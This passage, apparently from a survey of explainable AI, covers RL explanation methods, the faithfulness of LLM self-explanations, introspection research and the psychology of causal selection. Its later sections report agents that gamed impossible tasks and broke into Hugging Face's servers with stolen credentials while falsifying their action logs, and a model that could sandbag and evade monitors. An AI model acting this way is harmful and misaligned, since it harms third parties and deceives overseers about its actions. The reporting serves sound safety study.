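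Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. During training it had sometimes attacked at random, and its predictions still factored in such attacks. The bars accurately showed the agent's learned predictions, but those predictions no longer matched its behavior.

More explanation did not always help people predict the next attack. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants complained that they had too much to take in.

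### A causal graph from actions to rewards

Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain, but not how the action would bring it about. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds the missing steps with a structural model like those used to define actual causes. Its variables are features of the state, and each arrow between them is labeled with an action. In a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, building supply depots raises their number, which helps the agent train an army to destroy enemy units and buildings. A person draws the arrows, and a program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's experience in training.

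To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the explainer follows the arrows from that action to the reward. It keeps the beginning and end of the chain and drops most of the steps in between.

To answer "Why didn't you build barracks?", it also follows the chain for barracks and estimates the state in which building them would have been best. In the published example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, while the alternative state has three depots and two barracks. Only the number of depots differs, so the answer is that the agent was aiming for more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The answer applies Lipton's difference condition, although its wording leaves out the comparison between one depot and three.

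The graph represents how the game works, and the explainer has to assume that the agent acts sensibly within it. A badly trained agent that built depots for no good reason could get the same explanation. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by checking whether the model can predict the agent's next action. Its best accuracy ranged from 94.7% in StarCraft II to 56.9% for a walking robot, whose continuous movements the model handles poorly.

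They also ran a study with 120 people, who watched clips of the game and then predicted the agent's next action eight times. Those who had read causal explanations got about 5.5 predictions right on average, compared with 4.2 for those who had read none. The difference was significant, but the group with causal explanations did not rate their understanding or their trust in the agent significantly higher.

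### CausalXRL

The main weakness of this approach is that somebody has to draw the graph. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn it from recorded games instead. They also criticise tying each arrow to an action, which in a game with many units mostly yields facts any viewer can see, such as that attacking units damage the enemy's base.

Experts first choose the features. For MicroRTS, a small strategy game, the features are the number of units of each type on each side. For every ordered pair of features, a program estimates how raising one would change the other, with the rest held constant. It draws an arrow between them if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. A *global* graph summarises all the recorded games, and a *local* graph gives the strength of each effect in one situation. For example, a local graph might show that barracks lead to more ranged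 units, which reduce the enemy's heavy units.

Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning. In a small version of MicroRTS, the graphs predicted the agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. The test left out situations where the graph gave no cause for the action.

A missing arrow is weak evidence that there is no effect. In one example, the standard threshold removed the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units, even though barracks produce heavy units in the game.

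### Showing similar situations

A *dataset similarity explanation* searches recordings of the agent for a situation like the present one and plays a video of what the agent did next. It uses neither reward types nor a causal graph, so nobody has to name features or specify the causal links between them.

Viewers have to infer the agent's reasons from the video, much as they would after watching a stranger for a while. The video can also mislead them if two situations look alike but differ in something that affects the policy's choice of action.

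### Can people tell what the agent is trying to do?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared this method with three others. They trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- one point for every dot eaten;
- one point for every energy pill or ghost eaten;
- half a point for every step survived;
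- minus half a point for every step survived, which rewards losing a life quickly.

The 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well they understood the explanations.

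| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the videos, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with at most nine for any other explanation. About five would be expected to do so by guessing.

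Participants shown reward forecasts did better than chance mainly because of one goal. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, they identified it 50.5% of the time, probably because only that agent's forecasts showed negative rewards. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated their understanding almost equally for the videos and for the sentences about the next action, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They rated the reward forecasts lowest on all three scales, although the forecasts led to the second-best accuracy.

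Participants' confidence in an answer predicted its accuracy better for the videos than for the sentences. For the videos, accuracy rose from 31.2% when participants were unconfident to 60.3% when they were very confident. For the sentences, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and about 28% of those were correct. Very confident answers about the sentences were correct only 20.8% of the time.

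The videos may have done better because they show the agent playing. Any footage of an agent chasing ghosts might reveal its goal, and the study had no comparison group that watched ordinary clips of the same agent. The task also favoured explanations that cover the agent's behaviour beyond its next action, which only two of the four did. Those two came first and second, and the same research group had invented both earlier.

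Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, that the main task had no attention checks, and that the agents sometimes did poorly at their own goals.

### What eight experts thought of CausalXRL

The ratings for CausalXRL were much higher. Zhang and colleagues recruited eight experienced players of strategy games, who gave the local graphs an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents, 4.50 for satisfaction, and 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act as explained. The global graphs scored 4.50 for understanding but only 3.75 for containing enough information.

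The experts also predicted what would happen next in the game. They got eight out of eight answers right with local graphs and four out of eight without them, when they could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory.

Sixteen answers are too few to establish how much the graphs help. Some questions were also close to what the graphs display. One asked which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, so an expert with the graph could look for an arrow from the enemy's heavy units.

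The high ratings do not show that CausalXRL is better than the methods in the Ms. Pac-Man study, because the participants, games and questions were different and the experts did not give comparable ratings to another type of explanation. Towers and colleagues found that people can rate an explanation highly and still misread the agent, and the expert ratings alone cannot rule out that problem here.

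Watching a few experts closely can reveal problems that a multiple-choice survey would miss. One expert could not understand two arrows showing that ranged and heavy units each reduced the other, and needed the experimenter's help to see that they represented a choice between building one and building the other. The Ms. Pac-Man study is better evidence of whether an explanation conveys an agent's goal, because the researchers set the goals and could mark every answer right or wrong. Researchers could test CausalXRL the same way by training MicroRTS agents on different rewards and asking players to use the graphs to tell the agents apart.

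## Asking a language model to explain its own decision

The game-playing agents could not put their reasons into words, so researchers had to build explainers for them. A *large language model* (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, can write an explanation itself. If a bank asks an LLM to decide on the refused applicant's loan, the bank can add "and explain why", and the reply will include a *self-explanation*, the model's own written account of why it gave its answer. This takes seconds and needs no special software, and the applicant can ask follow-up questions.

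There is little reason to trust the result in advance, however. MYCIN's programmers linked its WHY command to the rules it used, but nobody builds such a link into an ordinary LLM, which writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) repeat Advait Sarkar's argument that this process has no access to information about how the model reached its answer. They add that training favours coherent and helpful text, and that LLMs tend to agree with their users. Both tendencies make an explanation more convincing whether or not it is true. In studies they cite, people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

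Suppose the LLM writes, "I refused because your income is low and your debt is high." A careful loan officer might write the same sentence, but so might an LLM whose decision had depended on the applicant's surname, because most of the refusal letters in its training data would have cited income and debt. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the surname mattered, so the bank would have to change the surname, run the model again and see whether the decision changed.

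### Explanations written before and after the answer

In an *after-the-fact explanation*, the model first writes its decision, such as "refused", and then continues the text with reasons. These reasons cannot have caused the refusal, because they did not exist yet. They may still be accurate if the computation that produced the refusal also shapes the explanation.

Many LLMs also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so this reasoning can affect the answer. That makes it more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. But much of the network's computation never appears in words. Before the model writes its first sentence, that computation could already have determined that it will refuse, and the written reasoning could then justify a decision already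 made.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that a request for an explanation affects how accurately LLMs answer. If a bank asks the model for reasons only when a customer complains, and reruns the application to get them, the explanation may come with a decision made differently from the original.

In early tests of faithfulness, researchers added a cue to the question that pushed the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the cue. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) uses a simple cue of this kind, adding "Hint: A" to the end of a multiple-choice question. If the model answers A with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed its answer. A chain of thought that argues for A without mentioning the hint therefore omits a cause of the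 answer.

Turpin and colleagues reported unfaithful chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Chen and colleagues tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Researchers can prove that an explanation left something out by planting a hidden cue in the question, but this method reveals much less about explanations of answers to ordinary questions, which have no planted cue.

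The method has also become less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such cues change newer models' answers less often. If a hint no longer changes the answer, there is no influence for the explanation to mention. The paper calls this the *vanishing signal problem*, and quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as acknowledging in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether its models' reasoning was faithful.

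### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In their test, one LLM answers a question and explains its answer. A second LLM, the *predictor*, has to guess how the first will answer a slightly different question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. (Other researchers run similar tests with human readers.) *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) compares the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions:

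*NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it. The gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is about 0.33, meaning the explanation removed a third of the errors. An increase from 90% to 100% would also be a gain of 0.10, but its NSG would be 1 because no errors would remain. An NSG of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative NSG means it made the predictions worse.

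The small loan decision shows which explanations score well on the measure. Ten other applications differ from the refused one in one or two inputs, and the loan rule approves four of them. Suppose an LLM applies the rule perfectly, and an observer who does not know the rule guesses that all ten will also be refused. The observer then reads one of the following explanations and takes it literally.

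| Explanation | Correct predictions out of 10 | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | |
| "You have applied for several other loans recently." | 6 | 0 |
| "With high income or low debt, I would have approved you." | 7 | 0.25 |
| "With high income or low debt, and a clean history, I would have approved you." | 9 | 0.75 |
| The whole loan rule | 10 | 1 |

The explanation about other loans is false and rightly scores zero. But the next one is true of this applicant and still scores only 0.25, because it leads the observer to expect approvals for people with a bad payment history. NSG therefore measures how much an explanation conveys about nearby cases, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. An explanation could also score well by describing a process different from the model's, if that process gives the same answers in nearby cases.

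### What 18 models' explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven sets of yes-or-no questions. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or what to do in a moral dilemma. Most of the 7,000 question pairs came from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the medically impossible patients that artificial edits can create. Five smaller or cheaper LLMs served as predictors.

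Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

NSG varied widely by topic, such as 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave better explanations than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

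Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because LLMs do not always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78%. The model's actual NSG was 36%, so inconsistent answers explain less than half of the shortfall.

Any sensible discussion of the question might have helped the predictors, even if it did not describe the model's own reasoning. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

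| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, predictors benefited more from a model's own explanations than from another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the advantage is small. Other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so the predictors probably learned mostly how a capable LLM tends to approach such questions.

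### The trolley case

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest.

In one example, a version of the trolley problem, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the men and the women. By its stated principle, GPT-5.2 should have gone straight again, but it swerved, so the four men died in both versions.

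The explanation was plausible and took a respectable position in moral philosophy, but it left out the pedestrians' sex, the only difference between the two versions. Each model answered each question only once, so the switch could in principle be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

The other results do not support the general claim that LLMs hide their biases behind principles. When the models had to guess people's incomes, a change in sex, race or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but a change in education did, by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.6 (the paper gives both figures). Mayne and colleagues think most failures occur because complicated judgements are hard to put into words.

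All of these questions had yes-or-no answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. A good average also gives little assurance about one applicant's letter. If a bank sent 10,000 explanations and 6% were as misleading as those in the study, 600 customers would have a wrong idea of what to change.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

A bank could instead ask an LLM for a counterfactual explanation by telling it to edit the application just enough to change its own decision. The advantage is that anyone can check the explanation by giving the edited application back to the model. If the LLM changes long employment to short and still refuses the application, its explanation was wrong.

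Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text to reverse its judgement, and judged the edited text. The *flip rate* is the share of edits that changed the judgement.

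The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the right answer. Most edits left the text close to the original.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a *rationale-guided* prompt, in which they told the model to identify the main reasons for its judgement first and then edit those parts. The edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, but the flip rate fell, so the explanations were more plausible but less faithful. Comparing the edits only with human reasoning would have missed the loss of faithfulness. Keeping the original judgement and the edit in a single conversation worked better, and gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons.

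An edit may be too small to change the answer, or it may change the answer but alter so much that nobody learns which part mattered. Asking for the smallest possible edit makes the second problem less likely but the first more likely. Mayne and another group of colleagues studied such edits in 2025 and stated their conclusion in the title, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

A model can achieve a high flip rate without self-knowledge. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review would change almost any model's judgement, so a large LLM could succeed using general knowledge of reviews. To demonstrate self-knowledge, it has to do better than an outsider with the same information.

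### The case for privileged access

*Privileged access* means that a model can get at facts about its own workings that other models can't get at as easily, or at all. Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training LLMs to explain a *target model*. They first measured facts about the target by experiment, then trained several *explainer models* on tens of thousands of examples. If privileged access exists, a copy of the target should learn to explain the target better than a different model does.

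The experiment most relevant to explaining decisions used the hints described earlier. For each question, the explainer had to state whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be. In a second experiment, the explainer had to predict the result of replacing some of the target's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while reading, with activations from a different sentence. Both experiments used Qwen3-8B as the target.

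| Explainer | Correct about removing a hint | Correct about replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The trained copy clearly did best. The last row is just as important because most people who ask an LLM for its reasons use a model without this training. Untrained Qwen predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although it changed in about half.

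A third experiment suggests that the advantage comes from being similar to the target model and does not require being identical to it. The explainers had to describe what kinds of text trigger particular patterns in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77, which is not a significant difference. Qwen3-8B scored 70. A much larger Llama model scored 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first aligned its activations with the target's.

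The result for the hints could also be explained without the model inspecting its own workings. A copy of Qwen has difficulty with the same questions as the original, so it may have learned to predict that a hint will sway the original wherever the copy itself is unsure. This would still be useful, and still an advantage over Llama. But a bank that wants to know whether low debt would have changed a decision can change the debt and run the original model again, without training a copy to predict the result.

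### The case against

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, counting a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal state than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. They compare what weaker definitions count as introspection to someone being shown a thermometer after a nap, reading it and correctly reporting a fever. That person has not introspected, since anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

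Their experiments concern *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into an LLM's choice of words. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a "crazy" sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting was. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and in both cases they did no better than guessing.

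This is good evidence that a confident self-report can be based on surface clues, but weaker evidence about self-reported reasons for decisions. Software applies the temperature after the network has calculated how likely each word is, so the network may contain no trace of the setting. But the applicant's income can affect the decision only by passing through the network.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments that had seemed to show introspection, drawing on research into how people often explain their own behaviour wrongly. In one earlier experiment, an LLM read a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and had to report how strongly its stored knowledge was competing with the statement. The correct answers came from measurements of the LLM's activations, so success looked like introspection. But a simple classifier that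 saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", did at least as well. In one comparison, with three possible answers, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the LLM 48%. The LLM could therefore have reached its score from the names alone, without introspection.

In another experiment, Anthropic had altered the activations of its Claude models to push them towards a concept, and the models could sometimes detect the change. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The four open models they tested often reported that somebody had altered their activations when nobody had. The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify what it was. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude version Anthropic had tested, so they could not check whether it would make the same mistake.

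They also argue that introspection requires a model to represent its own states *as* its own, in addition to having privileged access to them. Some computer programs do something similar when they obtain a description of their own data as well as use it. An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number is too high would be accurate, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense.

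The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Li and colleagues found that models need training before they can explain themselves well, and Singh and colleagues studied models without that training. The argument about self-representation matters for claims about machine minds, but the loan applicant only needs an explanation that depends on whatever caused the refusal. The evidence that models without such training can give one is the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured, which is too small to justify relying on an unchecked self-explanation.

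### What training can add

Training can make self-reports much more accurate, as the jump from 8.9% to 83.4% shows. But an accurate report can still be based on the wrong information. Suppose nearly every applicant with low income also has high debt. An LLM could learn to report "the debt was high" by looking only at the income, and it would usually be right. The report would be false for an applicant with low income and low debt.

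Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this *causal bypass*. They trained LLMs to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron, because researchers can measure and change these exactly. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. But when they changed a neuron's value while the model was running, the reports generally did not follow the change if the neuron was in a later layer. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that normally accompany it.

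Their remedy is to make such replacements during training and reward the model for reporting the new value, so that a model relying on other signals gets the answer wrong. This removed most of the bypass and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training, although adding more of them mainly required more data.

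The reasons for a loan refusal are much harder to explain than one neuron, because they may involve thousands of neurons and there is no agreed way to measure them. The work still gives a practical rule, which is that anyone who trains a model to explain itself should test its explanations on cases where they have changed the cause but not the factors that usually accompany it. Li and colleagues likewise advise checking self-explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

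### Reconstructing why agents attacked Hugging Face

Sometimes the people investigating a decision cannot ask the model about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research tried to establish why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because it was an internal model that OpenAI had since made inaccessible.

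The investigators worked from what the agents had written at the time. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and chain of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators pieced together the following account by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

1. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to cheat.
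2. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves.
3. They believed that the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly.
4. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, and about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack.

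METR concludes that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. The support for this contrastive explanation goes beyond what the agents wrote about themselves, because agents that could already generate the flags had little reason to steal them. In Malle's terms, the explanation cites a desire to pass and a belief that the scorer included a certain check. That belief was false, as far as METR knows, because OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

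It is less clear why so many agents joined in. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that their training had included collaboration with other agents, which might explain the inclination. Malle would call that training a causal history, so even an honest agent may never mention it in its chain of thought. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

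In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their actions by making it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. All the cases that METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents did not seem to try to falsify their chains of thought. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what they write there.

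The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they left most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's account of the motives therefore depends partly on one LLM's explanation of what other LLMs had written.

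### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

This kind of investigation works only if models write down what matters. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's *monitorability*, or how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning, was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's fuller technical document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

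In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

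Better behaviour does not make the reasoning a better explanation. A chain of thought that leaves out a reason looks exactly like one from a model that never had that reason. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses *looped Transformers*, networks that pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly so they can do more computation before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, who fear that other companies will copy the technique and extend it until no human can follow a model's reasoning. They are not necessarily worried that the design makes Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry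 standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

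## Choosing which causes to mention

An explainer usually finds more causes for a decision than people want to hear. The loan refusal has two, low income and high debt, but a refusal by a credit model with hundreds of inputs could have dozens. *Causal selection* means picking one or two of an event's many causes to give as the explanation.

A foil narrows the choice of causes, but both causes remain when the applicant asks why the bank refused them rather than approving them. To mention only one, the bank needs another way to choose.

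### Abnormal causes

If someone drops a lit match in a forest and starts a fire, people say the match caused it. The fire also needed oxygen, but hardly anyone would mention that. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people look for an *abnormal condition*, something that distinguishes this case from normal ones. Here that condition is the match, since forests always contain oxygen but rarely contain lit matches.

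Most psychologists had assumed that people look for a cause that *covaries* with the effect, meaning that it tends to be present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. *Attribution in Conversational Context* reported later experiments that instead supported the view that people look for an abnormal condition. Cheng and Novick (1991) kept covariation but limited it to a *focal set*, the events that the context implies. Among ordinary forests, for example, oxygen cannot covary with fire because all of them have it. On either account, an explainer has to know which cases to compare with the one being explained.

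"Normal" can also mean "permitted". In a well-known experiment, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that people were significantly less inclined to say so when professors were allowed to take pens too. In another version, professors always took pens against the rules, while assistants were allowed to but never did. Participants still mostly picked the professor, so the rule mattered more to them than what usually happened.

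One explanation is that people are judging blame rather than causation. In 2009, the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued instead that people find it easier to imagine a normal event in place of an abnormal one than the reverse. People readily imagine the professor not taking the pen, and see that the receptionist would then have had one.

### Controllable and deliberate causes

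People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. In a 1991 experiment by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues, participants read about a man who was delayed several times on his way home and arrived too late to save his wife. When they imagined how the story might have gone differently, they mostly changed his decision to stop at a bar rather than the unavoidable delays. John McClure and colleagues found a similar preference for deliberate acts, such as arson, over natural events that played the same part in a story.

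This preference suits the loan applicant, who can probably pay off a debt more easily than get a much better-paid job. But the loan rule does not record which inputs an applicant can change, so somebody has to give the explainer that information.

### Simple explanations

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Participants had to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both, and two other diseases could cause one each. When participants did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

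That could be sensible, since having two diseases at once is often less likely than having one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers between eight groups. One group was told that 50 aliens had the single disease, and that 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both of the other two, so the pair is about twice as likely as the single disease.

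Across the eight groups, 71% chose the single disease. The share fell as the pair became more likely, but over a third still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as likely. On average, participants answered as if they had first believed the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one, then correctly accounted for the numbers. Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the reason, since 69% of participants could solve a similar probability problem, and those who did were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

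In another experiment, people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. But people could choose the complex explanation when the probabilities clearly favoured it. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, an experiment with 544 adults, found a strong preference for a single cause in problems like the alien one, but only a modest preference when the alternative was two causes that together produced a single effect. The loan refusal is of the second kind, so applicants may not mind hearing two reasons.

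The bank also has a different task from Lombrozo's participants, who had to work out which explanation was true. It knows that both causes are real and is deciding how many to mention.

### Why a probability is not enough

Among participants who knew how common the diseases were, about half gave probability as their reason for choosing an explanation. But a probability is rarely a satisfying explanation in itself, as in Miller's example of the exam mark.

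Suppose that 80% of applicants have low income, 10% have high debt, 50% have a clean history and 50% have long employment, and that these features are independent. The bank then refuses 72% of all applicants and about 78% of those with low income. It could truthfully tell our applicant, "We refuse 78% of people with your income." It could tell the same thing to someone with low income and a bad history, whom it would have refused at any income. Neither would learn what made the difference in their own case.

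### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues turned the findings about abnormal causes into a formula for how strongly people will regard something as a cause. They assume that people judge a cause by imagining how things might have gone, and that people imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones.

- When people imagine the cause absent, they check its *necessity*: with everything else as it really was, would the outcome have failed to happen?
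- When people imagine the cause present, they check its *sufficiency*: would the outcome still have happened if other circumstances had been different?

The strength of the cause is the average result of these checks:

*strength = (chance of imagining it absent × necessity) + (chance of imagining it present × sufficiency)*

For the loan refusal, we hold the applicant's clean history and long employment fixed, and assume that people imagine each level of income and debt as often as it occurs among applicants. Low income and high debt are each necessary, because the bank would have approved the application if either had been absent. High debt is sufficient only if income is low, which has a probability of 0.8, while low income is sufficient only if debt is high, which has a probability of 0.1.

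| Cause | Imagined absent × necessity | Imagined present × sufficiency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.9 × 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Low income | 0.2 × 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.28 |

The formula predicts that people would name the high debt, but nobody has measured how people judge this refusal.

The strength of one cause also depends on how normal the other is. If 90% of applicants had high debt, low income would score 0.92 instead of 0.28. Earlier experiments found this effect in people. In one, a player won a game that required both heads on a coin flip and a high enough roll of two dice. Participants were less inclined to say he won because of the coin flip when the roll he needed was very unlikely.

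More surprisingly, the formula predicts that people will name the more ordinary of two causes when either alone would have produced the outcome. Suppose another applicant, Dora, has high income, low debt, a clean history and long employment. Her high income would have been enough for approval, and so would her low debt. Neither was necessary, so the first half of the formula is zero and the strength of each cause is just the chance of imagining it present. That chance is 0.9 for low debt and 0.2 for high income, so people should name low debt.

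Icard and colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments. In one story, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy are in a room together, and Billy is or is not supposed to be there. In another version, one person is enough to set it off. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The other experiment used stories in which an event was likely or unlikely, instead of allowed or forbidden. The two experiments had 426 and 370 participants, not counting those excluded for wrong answers to check questions.

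| What made the cause abnormal | Causes needed | Rating when normal | Rating when abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Both | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| It broke a rule | Either | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| It was unlikely | Both | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| It was unlikely | Either | 4.67 | 3.89 |

As predicted, abnormal causes got higher ratings when both causes were needed and lower ratings when either was enough. Blame alone doesn't easily explain this, since Billy did something wrong in both versions but participants regarded him as less of a cause when either was enough. Blame may still play a part. When both causes were needed, breaking a rule raised the ratings less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people are reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for it.

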